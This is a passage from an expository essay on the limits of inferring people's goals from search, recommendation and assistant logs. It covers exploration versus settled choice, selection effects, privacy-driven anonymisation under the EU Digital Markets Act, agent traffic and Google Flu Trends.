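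Finally, the user may have believed a wrong answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones, and least satisfied when the AI declined to answer. Explaining a refusal made people considerably more satisfied with it. The experiment didn't measure whether people stopped writing, but it's reasonable to expect that someone content with a made-up answer will often leave without complaint. A developer who counts silence as success would then credit the assistant for the false answer, and might penalise an honest refusal if the user kept asking.

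Even asking the user doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), an Intercom customer points out that people sometimes confirm that a fix worked and later discover that it didn't, and asks the company to count how many people open a new conversation within a set time. This would catch some false resolutions, but it would also count satisfied customers who return with an unrelated question, unless someone compares the topics of the two conversations. It would miss anyone who never discovers the mistake or has no reason to report it. If an assistant wrongly tells the runner that it is safe to race on Sunday, the runner may thank it and leave, and the injury will appear in the log only if the runner comes back to ask about it.

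## Exploring, struggling and settled choice

People often choose something to find out whether they like it. Researchers call this exploration, and contrast it with exploitation, which is choosing whatever already seems best. A log records either one as a click or an order, so an analyst who treats every choice as a preference will misread the exploratory ones.

Suppose a woman has ten dinners out left before she moves to another city. Her usual restaurant is worth 7 to her per visit. A new one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 9, and she will know which after one visit. She can stay with the usual place, or try the new one first and then go to whichever is better.

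| | New restaurant is worth 9 | New restaurant is worth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the usual place | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Try the new place first | 10 × 9 = 90 | 4 + 9 × 7 = 67 | 78.5 |

On the first night the new restaurant is worth 6.5 on average, less than the usual 7. She goes anyway, because what she learns will help her choose on the other nine nights. An observer who sees this visit and concludes that she prefers the new restaurant will be wrong half the time.

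Her choice also depends on how many dinners she has left. With n dinners left, trying the new place first is worth 8n − 1.5 on average and staying with the usual one is worth 7n. Trying the new place is therefore better by n − 1.5, which is a gain with two or more dinners left and a loss with one. If she still hadn't tried it by her last night, she would go to the usual one, even though her tastes and beliefs hadn't changed. The restaurant's records wouldn't show that she was about to move.

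### Exploration in real choices

*Recommender for Its Purpose* (2024) analysed food-delivery orders from three cities in different countries. Repeat orders were common in all three, and the customer's situation affected repeat orders and orders from new places differently. Separate recommendations for each worked better than one general model. This suggests that reordering and trying a new place are different kinds of decision, but a customer may also try a new place because the usual one is closed.

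It can be hard to tell which restaurants are new to a customer. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* used 1,613,968 orders that 195,333 customers placed through the delivery service Deliveroo in February and March 2018, or about eight each. An analyst with only those two months of data couldn't tell whether a customer's first recorded order from a restaurant was their first ever or a return to an old favourite.

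Laboratory experiments give better evidence about why people explore. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, participants chose between pairs of tables to learn about. Their remaining uncertainty about each table best predicted their choices. Simulated learners who chose the more uncertain table kept returning to the tables that were hardest to learn, so an analyst who counted visits might mistake the most confusing tables for the favourites.

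In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had people choose repeatedly between musical styles and recorded how satisfied they were after each choice. People explored more at the start when the styles were unfamiliar, and kept exploring to some extent throughout. A log of plays would contain their choices but not their satisfaction.

### Long searches

In an exploratory search, a person wants to learn about a subject, compare options or investigate a question, not just look up a fact. Such a search usually takes several queries, but so does a search for a simple fact that the person can't find.

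To tell exploring from struggling, Hassan, White and colleagues (*Struggling or Exploring?*, 2014) sampled 3,000 sessions from Bing's logs for March 2013, each with at least three different queries on one subject. Crowd workers looked at the queries, clicks, times and pages, and judged 40% of the sessions to be exploring, 23% exploring with some struggle, and 36% struggling. In one struggling session, someone kept rewording a question about whether they had to buy new tax software every year. In an exploring session, someone moved from "career development advice" to "what is a resume".

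The number of queries was no help, since exploring sessions averaged 4.50 different queries and struggling ones 4.36. The wording was more useful. The researchers compared each query with the first one in its session:

similarity = number of words the two queries share / number of different words in both together

The queries "cheap tax software" and "tax software prices" share two of their four distinct words, which gives 2/4 = 0.5. Later queries stayed similar to the first one when people were struggling and became less similar when they were exploring. Explorers also clicked more results late in the session.

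The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the workers' labels, counting "exploring with some struggle" as exploring.

| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always choose the commoner label) | 64% |
| First query, its topic and how other people behaved after it | 74% |
| The same, plus the person's behaviour up to the third query | 80% |
| The whole session | 82% |

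More than half of the improvement came from information available before the person clicked anything. People were usually exploring in sessions about shopping or entertainment, and more often struggling in sessions about software. This pattern is useful for finding subjects that a search engine handles badly, but someone who can't find the one dress they want may look like they are exploring.

Hassan and colleagues acknowledge that the workers weren't the searchers, and that the classifier may have learned what mattered to the workers. The workers had also read a definition of exploring as open-ended and many-sided. They would therefore look for queries that changed subject, so the result about wording may partly reflect the definition. In the knee-pain log, the second and third queries each share only one word out of five with the first, which makes the session look like exploring. That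 is correct for the journalist, but the runner was struggling to find exercises that would help before Sunday.

According to *Feature Modulation to Improve Struggle Detection in Web Search* (2021), studies of struggling in search logs usually rely on labels that third parties add afterwards. Those labels are especially hard to assign under a definition like Luo's, in which struggling involves negative emotions such as frustration as well as effort. Athukorala et al. (2016) assigned the tasks themselves, so they didn't have to guess the type. Three were exploratory, such as planning, and three were lookups, such as finding a fact. But people exploring a subject because a researcher asked them to may stop sooner than people who are curious about it.

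### Do some people always explore?

An analyst could also consider how a person usually searches. In *Investigating Behavioral Variability in Web Search*, White and Drucker (2007) recorded the browsing of 2,527 volunteers over five months. They turned each search into a string of letters, with S for a results page, B for any other page and b for going back. Someone who opens one result and stops produces SB. Someone who opens a result, goes back to the results page and opens another produces SBbSB. The distance between these strings is 3, because three letters must be added to turn the first into the second.

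White and Drucker measured how varied each person's searching was by finding the search that was closest on average to all of that person's other searches, and using that average distance as a score. About 17% of people scored 14 or less. They were called "navigators" because they tended to take direct routes and return to familiar sites. About 3% scored 75 or more. These "explorers" typed many queries, often went back to try another path, and visited many new sites. Navigators and explorers made about the same mix of navigational, informational and other queries.

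This suggests that people have different styles, but White and Drucker didn't test whether someone who explored in December still did so in April. Long strings can also differ by more letters than short ones, so people with complicated tasks would tend to score higher even if their style were the same. The similar mix of queries doesn't rule this out, because an informational query might be part of a simple task, such as checking a date, or a complicated one, such as choosing a house.

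The query also greatly affected how much behaviour varied. Of the 20 queries that led to the least varied behaviour, 18 were navational, while 16 of the 20 with the most varied behaviour were informational. White and Drucker suspected that the query often matters more than the person, and recommended relying on the query when in doubt.

### Adding mental states to a log

Language models can now label what searchers might have been thinking in far more sessions than people could read. In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer (2026) used them to label 532,673 actions in about 51,000 sessions from AOL's search log, the programming forum Stack Overflow and the film-rating site MovieLens. One model proposed a label for each action. A second model looked for alternative explanations and then, in a separate step, chose the final label. The six labels come from information foraging theory and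 include "poor scent", for results that don't help, and "foraging success", for finding what one needs.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer checked the system against labels that three doctoral students had given to 500 sessions, and it matched 92.4% of them. However, the researchers had adjusted the prompts on those same sessions until the system reached this figure, and had used a few of the sessions as examples in the prompts. Accuracy on new sessions is therefore probably lower. The students were also guessing what the searchers had been thinking, and Zerhoudi and Granitzer describe the labels as inferences, not measurements.

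They also tested whether the labels helped to predict behaviour. Any extra input can change how well a model learns, so they trained a third version on labels shuffled within each session. The table shows F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

| Prediction | No labels | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL: will the next action explore something new? | 0.719 | 0.738 | 0.741 |
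| AOL: will the session continue? | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| MovieLens: will the next rating be high? | 0.667 | 0.709 | 0.703 |

On the AOL log, the real labels were about as useful as the shuffled ones. On MovieLens, the real labels were slightly better, but that doesn't show they captured the viewers' thoughts. The language models treated a high rating as evidence of "foraging success", so the labels may only have passed on information about earlier ratings. The models also read each whole session before labelling it, so a label could reflect what the person did next.

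### Mistaking a trial for a taste

An assistant with a memory can mistake a brief experiment for a lasting preference. Suppose a man asks for vegan recipes for a week to see whether he could eat vegan, and the assistant saves the note "user is vegan". According to *PersistBench* (2026), many deployed assistants include everything they have saved about a user in each new session. When the man asks for dinner ideas a month later, he may get only vegan ones. If he picks one, the log will seem to confirm the note. A feed that narrows what it offers can seem to confirm its own guesses in the same way.

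*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes over-personalisation as a recognised failure, in which personal details make an answer distracting, sycophantic or intrusive. *TransMem* (2026) notes that outdated preferences, passing states and current intentions are often mixed in the same conversations. Its system records each change in preference separately, so that an assistant can find out which preference replaced which. This would help if the man mentioned that he had gone back to eating meat. But if he only stops asking for vegan recipes, there may be no change to record. A note that he "tried vegan recipes for a week in March" would be more accurate and easier to ignore later.

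The opposite mistake is to end a search that the person wanted to keep open. Someone curious about nursing might ask what nurses do all day, and get a recommended course and an offer to start the application. Some measures of success encourage this. In one of their tests, Zerhoudi and Granitzer counted an AOL search as successful if the person finished within three queries. By that standard, someone who enjoys an evening of reading about a subject has failed. But crowd workers in Hassan and colleagues' study judged more than 75% of the exploring sessions fully successful, although these averaged more than four queries.

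In the restaurant example, an assistant that knew how much the woman would like the new restaurant could raise her average from 78.5 to 80, by sparing her the first visit if the place was bad. An assistant that always sent her to her usual restaurant would lower it to 70. Letting her explore is therefore much better than guessing that she has finished exploring. That could change if trying an option demanded more of her than a mediocre dinner, as a nursing course would.

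### What repeated choices show

An analyst can reply that waiting is enough. By the second dinner, the woman knows how good both restaurants are, and her choices from then on show which one she prefers. More generally, someone who keeps choosing the same thing after trying the alternatives probably likes it best.

Exploration can even make preferences easier to infer. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, studied learners who repeatedly choose between options with unknown payoffs, a problem known as a bandit. They showed that an observer can estimate the payoffs from the choices alone if the learner follows a certain kind of rule. In a simplified version, the learner gives each option a score and always picks the highest:

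score = average payoff so far + B / √(number of tries)

The second term is a bonus for options the learner knows little about, and an option's bonus shrinks each time the learner tries it. Because the learner always picks the option with the highest score, the scores stay roughly equal. Suppose B is 10, and the observer sees 100 tries of option 1 and 25 of option 2. The bonuses are 1 and 2, so option 1's average payoff must be about 1 higher. If the learner had tried option 2 only 4 times, its bonus would be 5 and the difference would be about 4.

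But the observer has to know the rule, and nobody knows a real person's B. If B were 20, the same counts would imply differences twice as large. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) has the more modest aim of recovering the learner's own estimates of the options. A search company usually can't see the payoffs, so it can't identify the option that is truly best.

Repetition doesn't always mean that someone has finished exploring, either. In the *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration* experiment, people preferred to sample the option they were less certain about, but at first they also chose the same option several times in a row until they had learned enough about it. Someone who searches for information about nursing five times may still be finding out whether the job interests them.

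People can also stop exploring because of an unlucky start. Suppose 200 people each try a new restaurant, and half of the restaurants are good. Dinner at a good restaurant is worth 9 on most nights but 4 on one night in ten, while dinner at a bad one is always worth 4. On average, 110 people get a bad dinner, 100 at bad restaurants and 10 at good ones. If each has nine dinners left and a usual place worth 7, all 110 are right to go back to it, given what they know. Their records look identical, with one visit to the new place and nine to the old one, although 10 of them would have been better off with the new one.

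Others never try the alternative. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied a two-day strike in February 2014 that closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. They used travel-card records to identify 6,946 commuters who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. An analyst could reasonably have taken those journeys as evidence of settled preferences.

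Eight days after the strike ended, the share of commuters who had switched was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had travelled differently during the strike than among those who hadn't. Some people in the first group may have been about to change route anyway. Comparing people by whether their usual stations had closed avoids this problem and gives a difference of 2.6 points. But that figure is probably too low, because closed connecting stations also forced some people in the comparison group to find another route.

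Larcom and colleagues conclude that the switchers had found something better, since their old route was available again. They too are inferring a preference from repeated choices, but with better reason, because these people had tried both routes. The effect is small, so the old route may well have been better for most commuters. But the alternatives were crowded and had fewer trains during the strike, so some people may have rejected a route that would have suited them in a normal week.

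Choosing something repeatedly may also change what a person likes. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* proposes that people adjust their preferences to fit their past choices, so they come to like what they chose more and what they rejected less. Its first experiment supported this, and the idea also fits supermarket shoppers' habit of buying the same products again. A long run of identical choices could then reflect a real preference that began with a chance first choice. If the man who tried vegan recipes for a week keeps getting them from his assistant, he may come to prefer them, which would make the assistant's saved note about him accurate even though it was wrong at first.

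## Whose searches reach the log, and which are missing

In Broder's 2001 survey of AltaVista users, under 1% of the queries had sexual content, compared with about 12% in the search engine's log. The survey appeared in a pop-up window that most people ignored, and Broder attributed the difference to who chose to answer. This is a selection effect, a distortion caused by differences between the people or actions recorded and those that aren't.

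People looking for sexual content must have been much less willing to answer the survey than other searchers. Suppose 1,000 searchers saw the survey window, and 120 of them were looking for sexual content. About 100 of the 1,000 answered, and fewer than one of those came from the 120. The response rate would then be below 1% for that group and about 11% for everyone else. The real difference may be smaller, because the log counts queries while the survey went to users. Someone who typed ten sexual queries in an evening would appear ten times in the log but might see the window only once.

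So asking people what they want, the obvious way to check a guess based on a log, can miss whole kinds of search. Broder's log sample was also incomplete. Before judging the intent of 400 logged queries, he removed those not in English and the sexual ones, which made up about 10% of the English queries. He classed 30% of the rest as transactional. If all the sexual queries had been attempts to download pictures or videos, the transactional share of English queries would have been 37% (0.9 × 30% + 10%). Removing the sexual queries also made the log sample more like the survey, so it is less surprising that the two gave similar results.

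### Where searches drop out

An analyst sees a search only if it meets several conditions. The person must first have a need and notice it. For example, someone who thinks sore knees are normal at 68 won't look for a remedy. They must then put the need into words and type those words into this service, instead of asking a friend or using a rival service. They must also let the company record the search, and the record must survive any filtering for privacy or spam. An analyst who studies only current users will also miss people who have stopped using the service.

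The next table compares two invented groups of people with sore knees. One group wants exercises and the other fears a serious illness. Each percentage is the share of people who get through that stage.

| Stage | Want exercises | Fear a serious illness |
|---|---|---|
| Have the need and notice it | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Put it into words for a computer | 80,000 (80%) | 60,000 (60%) |
| Choose this search engine | 72,000 (90%) | 45,000 (75%) |
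| Allow recording | 54,000 (75%) | 27,000 (60%) |
| Survive filtering | 48,600 (90%) | 16,200 (60%) |
| Still use the service a year later | 38,880 (80%) | 9,720 (60%) |

Some worried people go straight to a doctor or try not to think about the problem instead of searching. Others use a search engine that promises privacy, or switch off their history. Worried people also type rarer words, such as the names of diseases, which a privacy filter is more likely to remove. Some stop searching because the results frightened them without helping.

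The two groups were the same size, but the log suggests that 80% of people want exercises and only 20% are worried. No single stage looks disastrous, but the differences multiply. Dividing the second group's percentage by the first group's at each stage gives

0.75 × 0.83 × 0.80 × 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.25

so the log contains one worried person for every four who want exercises.

This log covers 48,600 people, and one a hundred times larger would still put the worried share at 20%. If an analyst could instead question 100 people chosen at random from the original 200,000, and all of them answered honestly, the estimate would usually fall between 40% and 60%. The log's estimate is wrong because the groups drop out at different rates, not because many people drop out. If 99% of each group had dropped out, the remaining 2,000 people would still be half worried and half not.

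An analyst can in principle correct for this with the method engineers use for clicks. The chance of reaching the log is 38.88% for the first group and 9.72% for the second, and dividing each group's count by its chance gives 100,000 for both. But the analyst would need to know those chances, which aren't in the log. Correction is easier when people drop out for reasons the company records. If older people refused recording more often, but refusal was unrelated to goals among people of the same age, the company could give the remaining older people more weight. Such weighting can't correct the counts when people refuse because of their goals.

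How much selection matters also depends on how the log is used. Ranking pages well for a search engine's current users doesn't require data about people who never use it. The risk is greater when a developer uses the same log to teach an assistant what people with sore knees generally want, because the assistant will answer many people whose searches never reached the log.

### Who allows recording

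In mid-2026, Google began rolling out Search Services History, a setting that lets it train generative AI on saved searches. The setting saves what signed-in people do on Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News. According to Google, this can include queries, results, uploaded images, voice recordings and its AI's answers. Google disconnects the training data from people's accounts and keeps it for up to four years.

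Most people didn't have to do anything for the setting to take effect. Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations* explains that Google copies each person's latest choice for an older setting, Web & App Activity, so if that was on, the new one is on too. Search Engine Roundtable, a news site about search, published an email in which Google told users that the same rule would apply to saving their images and audio. Someone's searches can therefore be in the training data because of a choice they made about the older setting.

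Smalley (2026) reports in *Google to stop blocking search history for users* that many users and advocates criticized the change. Many people missed the email announcing it, which didn't mention AI in its subject line. In August a class-action law firm said it was investigating whether Google had used search histories for training without people's affirmative consent.

One complaint was that people could keep their searches out of AI training only by giving up their saved history. On 30 November 2026, Google announced a separate control that lets people opt out of training and keep their history (*We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*, 2026). McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reports that the control applies to future activity and will reach users worldwide in the coming months. Smalley notes that the announcement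 mentions only Search, Maps and Shopping, so it is unclear whether the control covers the other services.

The new control could change whose searches train the models. Suppose two people dislike AI training equally, but one relies on old searches for work and the other never looks at them. Under the summer's rules, the first had more to lose by opting out. Once the control arrives, both can opt out without that loss. This gives people a fairer choice, but it may make the training data less representative if people who object to training search for different things from people who don't.

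Neither Smalley's report nor Google's help pages give figures on how many people opt out, who they are or what they search for, so it is unknown whether they differ from other users. It has not been established that they are younger, more technical or more anxious about privacy, though that would be a natural guess.

Google doesn't train generative models on the history of accounts issued by schools and universities, so homework done on those accounts won't be in the data. It also uses filters meant to remove sensitive personal information, which could remove a larger share of searches about subjects like illness than of searches about shoes.

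People who switch their history off can still contribute to training if they send feedback. If they send it mainly when an answer annoys them, the data will contain their complaints but not their ordinary searches.

People can also hide a single search, because the recording setting applies only while they are signed in and they can delete items later. Someone who leaves recording on for years may still sign out before looking up a symptom or a divorce lawyer. Counting how many people allow recording would miss these hidden searches, because the person still appears in the log.

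### What anonymisation removes

Before a company shares a log, it removes details that could identify people. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decided how Google must do this when it shares search data with rivals under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for very large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must share data on queries, clicks, the ranking of results and what people viewed, and providers of chatbots with search functions can apply to receive it. Google must start sharing the data from January 2027, although it can challenge the decision in court (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

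Google had offered rivals a dataset since March 2024, but it included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly that text in the previous 13 months. The trade publication PPC Land, which examined most of the decision's full text, reports that this rule and a similar one for results removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches.

Google's rule can remove nearly all the different queries but a much smaller share of searches, because a few queries are very common and most are very rare. Suppose people make 1,000 searches. Ten popular queries are searched 65 times each, and the other 350 searches are all different. The rule would remove those 350 queries, which are 97% of the 360 different queries but only 35% of the searches. Similarly, in the real data, between 80% and 90% of the different queries typed over 13 months came from only one user each.

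The Commission's replacement checks the parts of a query instead of the whole. Software picks out names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, then splits the remaining text into words. The query is kept if each part has appeared in searches by more than 50 signed-in users. "Knee pain running mother 68" would probably pass even if nobody else had typed it. PPC Land reports that this threshold removes 10% to 20% of unique queries.

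Google instead proposed replacing each rare query with the closest common one. In an example from the decision, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow". The replacement had a similarity score of 0.97 out of 1, but it no longer shows that the person wanted a bus.

The Commission's method still removes some searches that would be especially useful for learning about people's goals, because it excludes the longest 5% of unique queries in each language. Someone who types "should I run a race on Sunday if my knee hurts going downstairs but not on the flat" has explained far more than someone who types "knee pain running", but their search is more likely to be removed.

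Searches by people in small groups can also be missing. Google must count how many signed-in users searched that day in the same language, from the same region and on the same type of device. If there were fewer than 1,000, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the search. This should affect few people, since the European Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000, but a search in Tamil from Malta is much more likely to be deleted than one in German from Berlin.

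Searches that survive also lose much of their context. The table shows what would happen to the log of the person with knee pain.

| In Google's log | In the data for rivals |
|---|---|
| The exact time of each query | The day |
| Three queries by one person | Three separate records in random order |
| 20 seconds on result 1 and four minutes on result 3 | A range for each duration |
| A click on a particular shop's advertisement | A click on an advertisement, without its address |

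Google must sort durations into five ranges, each containing a fifth of the visits in the person's group. A rival therefore can't tell whether someone stayed for more than 30 seconds unless one range ends there. A 30-second visit could also fall into different ranges for different groups.

The missing links between queries are a greater loss. Google may keep up to three of a person's queries together as a mini-session, but only if the person clicked a suggestion or typed a new query that contains the whole previous one. "Knee pain" can be linked to "knee pain running", but "knee pain running" can't be linked to "runner's knee exercises" or to the search for shoes, so a rival couldn't tell that one person made all three searches.

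This also distorts what the remaining pairs of queries show. If someone searches for "house" and then "house plans", the two queries stay linked, but "house" followed by "hugh laurie", the star of the television series, stays linked only if the person clicked a suggestion. A method that infers the meanings of "house" from what people type next would therefore rely mostly on people who add words to a query and would undercount those who start again with new ones.

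The Commission had a strong reason to break the links. In 2006 AOL released a search log that replaced each user's name with a code number. Outsiders could still identify a user by combining that person's searches about numb fingers, single men, a local landscaper and a surname. A chain of searches can reveal someone's goal because it contains details specific to their life, and those same details can identify them.

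Google and the Commission dispute how well the new method protects people. Google says it identified several individuals in under two hours using an earlier draft of the rules. The Commission replied that these were hand-picked worst cases, and that Google's testers faced none of the controls that recipients must accept. The Commission's own experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person. According to PPC Land, they were right as little as 10% of the time for searches on similar topics in a group of 1,000, and close to chance for unrelated ones. Their report gave a success rate of 20% for very similar searches in groups of 5,000, when the correct figure was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that didn't affect the findings.

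Google must share even less data from chat. It must include AI Mode, its conversational version of search, but only the first query of each session. If someone begins with "knee pain running" and then explains that their race is on Sunday, rivals will get the vague first query but not the explanation. The measures don't yet cover Gemini, because the Commission left it for further discussions with Google.

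Rivals may use the data to improve their search services, including the results a chatbot retrieves before it answers, but not to train general-purpose AI models. The shared log can therefore influence which page about knees an assistant retrieves, though developers can't use it to train the underlying language model on what people with sore knees tend to want.

### The American remedy

In the United States, the terms of sharing are less settled. A federal court ruled in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, and in 2025 ordered it to share data with qualified competitors. Google appealed. Reuters' *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that the company objected to giving data to generative AI companies such as OpenAI. MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports that in May the judge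 declined to suspend the order because sharing was still months away. The government must give 45 days' notice before any rival gets access, so that Google can ask again to suspend it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), also from May, gives late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 as the earliest expected time for access. The plaintiffs had not yet chosen the privacy safeguards, and Google has six months to apply them once they do. Until the safeguards are chosen, no one can say which searches will be removed from the American data. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. However, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on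 21 October, still listed oral argument as unscheduled.

### Searches that no person made

Logs also contain activity that doesn't come from people. Programs search to copy results, check a site's ranking or generate fraudulent clicks on advertisements. The European decision calls this invalid traffic, which it defines as activity that isn't genuinely human or doesn't come from genuine interest.

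Google blocks some automated queries before it shows any results, and those never reached the earlier dataset for rivals. But PPC Land reports that once a results page had appeared, the dataset included even clicks that Google's own systems would flag as spam, without marking them. Google must now remove these clicks using the methods it uses in its ordinary business. It objected that rivals could study what was missing and learn to evade its defences. Other companies worried that Google might use the rule to withhold useful data.

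AI agents are harder to classify. Suppose someone asks an agent to find good running shoes for a 68-year-old beginner. The agent types queries, opens pages and goes back to the results. If it uses an ordinary browser, the log may look much like a person's, but the model words the queries, and the time on each page depends on how fast the model reads. An agent that reads the page's code may also notice every result equally, in which case it would be wrong to correct its clicks for people's habit of looking at the top results first.

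A few users with agents could account for a large share of a log. If 99 people each submit one query and another person's agent submits 30 about running shoes, the agent produces 30 of the 129 queries, or 23%. An analyst who counted each query as a sign of demand would greatly overestimate interest in running shoes.

The agent's searches are machine-generated but come from a person's genuine interest in shoes, so it isn't obvious how to classify them under the European definition. If Google removes all agent searches, the data will leave out people who delegate their searches, along with the tasks they prefer to delegate, whereas keeping the searches will represent those people's needs through a model's search patterns. Labeling agent searches separately would be better than either, provided that agents identify themselves or Google can detect them.

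Filters meant to remove AI agents from a log will miss some agents and remove some people. A filter that checks for inhuman speed will miss an agent that pauses between clicks. It may also remove people whose behaviour is unusual, such as a blind person whose screen reader moves through a page in a fixed order.

### People who have left

A service loses data about its failures when the people it fails stop using it. Suppose 1,000 people try a new assistant, and it serves 700 of them well and 300 badly. Each month, 10% of the well-served people and half of the badly served people leave.

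| | Well served | Badly served | Share well served |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| After one month | 630 | 150 | 81% |
| After two months | 567 | 75 | 88% |
| After three months | 510 | 38 | 93% |

Satisfaction among current users would rise every month even though the assistant hasn't improved. If the developer trains the next version on the third month's conversations, fewer than one in ten users in that data will be people the assistant serves badly, down from three in ten at the start.

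Randomised tests only partly correct for the absence of people who have left. A company that tests a new version on half of its current users can learn whether it suits them, but it will undervalue a change that would have kept the people who left, because most of them aren't in the test. Including new users helps, as does following everyone who started in the same month and counting those who leave. Microsoft compares sessions per user, which also helps because people who stop coming back lower the average. Companies that receive Google's European data can't track users over time like this, because the records don't show whether searches a month apart came from the same person.

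People also leave a service because they no longer need it. A runner whose knee has healed has no reason to keep searching for exercises, and someone who was curious about nursing may have enrolled on a course. Their records end the same way as those of people who found the service useless. A company can ask former users why they left, but as with Broder's pop-up window, the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

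## How search engines and feeds shape the behaviour they record

Even a log that covered everyone would only show how people behave inside a particular product. Someone who types a query has usually seen the search box's suggestions, and someone who clicks a video in a feed could only choose from the videos on offer. Their actions depend on both what they want and what the company showed them.

### When the search box changes the search

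In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, a service that used searches to estimate how much flu there was. Its US estimates were meant to match the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC takes one or two weeks to publish this figure, while Google had an estimate in about a day.

Google's engineers counted how often people typed each of 50 million common queries in each week since 2003. A program then picked the 45 queries whose rises and falls best matched the CDC's past figures. As Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain, the model was linear on the log-odds scale:

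log odds(I) = a + b × log odds(Q)

Here Q is the share of all searches that used the chosen queries, and I is the share of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness. The log odds of a share p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The engineers chose a and b to fit past data.

Suppose b is 1 and flu-like illness accounts for 2% of visits. If people type the chosen queries twice as often, the estimate rises to 3.9%. That is about right if twice as many people are ill, but too high if the same number are ill and each searches twice as much.

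Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from search volume, relied on people searching in the same way from year to year. Their searches changed during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Cook and colleagues found fewer searches than expected about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up almost half of the model's search volume. The model missed the pandemic's first wave, so Google rebuilt it with about 160 queries, most of them about flu itself.

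The rebuilt model later erred in the opposite direction, overestimating flu. At the height of the 2012–13 season it put flu-like illness at 10.6% of visits, while the CDC's figure peaked at 6.1%, according to *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013). The model's peak also came three weeks late. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014).

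Google's engineers thought heavy news coverage had worried people into searching. News can do this, and Cook and colleagues left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their accuracy figures because media attention was so intense. But Lazer and colleagues doubt it explains two years of errors. The estimate was already about 65% too high in the first week of 2012, a year before the coverage Google blamed. They also think coverage of swine flu in 2009 was probably at least as heavy, yet the rebuilt model did well for that period. This argument is weak for the spring of 2009, because Google had fitted the model to those months. It is stronger for the autumn, when the model was running live and its peak of 7.1% was slightly below the CDC's 7.7%.

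Lazer and colleagues blame changes to Google's search engine for at least part of the model's errors. In June 2011, two months before those 108 weeks began, Google reported that it had started suggesting related searches alongside its results, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was listing possible diagnoses for symptoms such as fever and cough, which could prompt people to check whether they had flu or a cold. Searches for flu treatments and for ways to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors.

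This evidence is circumstantial. Google hadn't published the model's queries, so outsiders couldn't check whether the suggestions had led people to type them. Google could have tested this by hiding the suggestions from a random sample of users.

Google changed its flu model in 2013 to reduce spikes linked to news. The new estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Google stopped publishing estimates in 2015, according to *Social media*, an article on tracking outbreaks.

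The searches did contain useful information about flu. Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with the CDC's older figures, the time of year and Google's own recent errors. The average error over the 2013–14 season fell to 0.085 percentage points, compared with 0.211 for Flu Trends alone and 0.233 for a model without searches. The national data covered too few weeks to be conclusive, but the combined model also did significantly better across the regions of the country. This correction was possible because doctors provide a separate count of flu-like illness, whereas nobody publishes a weekly count of what searchers wanted.

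Suggestions can also change the wording of a single query. Suppose 100 people start typing "knee pain". Sixty of them mean to add "running", and the other 40 mean to add something more specific, such as "before a race" or "at 68". The search box suggests "knee pain running" because it is the most popular ending, and 20 of the 40 accept it as close enough. The log now contains 80 searches for "knee pain running" instead of 60, which makes the suggestion look more popular. It also lacks the endings those 20 people would have typed, which would have helped to tell them apart. The runner and the son in the knee-pain example may have typed the same query only because the search box suggested it to both of them.

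Query suggestions also affect methods that use a person's next query to estimate what they want, because some of those queries are suggestions the person accepted rather than wrote. The problem is worse in the search data that Google must share with European rivals, where clicking a suggestion is one of the few actions that keep two queries linked.

People also word their requests to suit the tool. The ChatGPT users in the diary study began with more personal questions than the Google users, but that doesn't show they had more personal goals. A developer who trains an assistant on search queries is using requests that people had shortened for a search engine.

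### Clicks that recommendations cause

Recommendations can affect what people do as well as the words they use. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) examines nine months of Amazon browsing by 2.1 million people who had agreed to share their history through a browser toolbar. About 30% of visits to product pages came from clicks on recommendations. But someone buying winter gloves who clicks on a recommended hat might have searched for one anyway.

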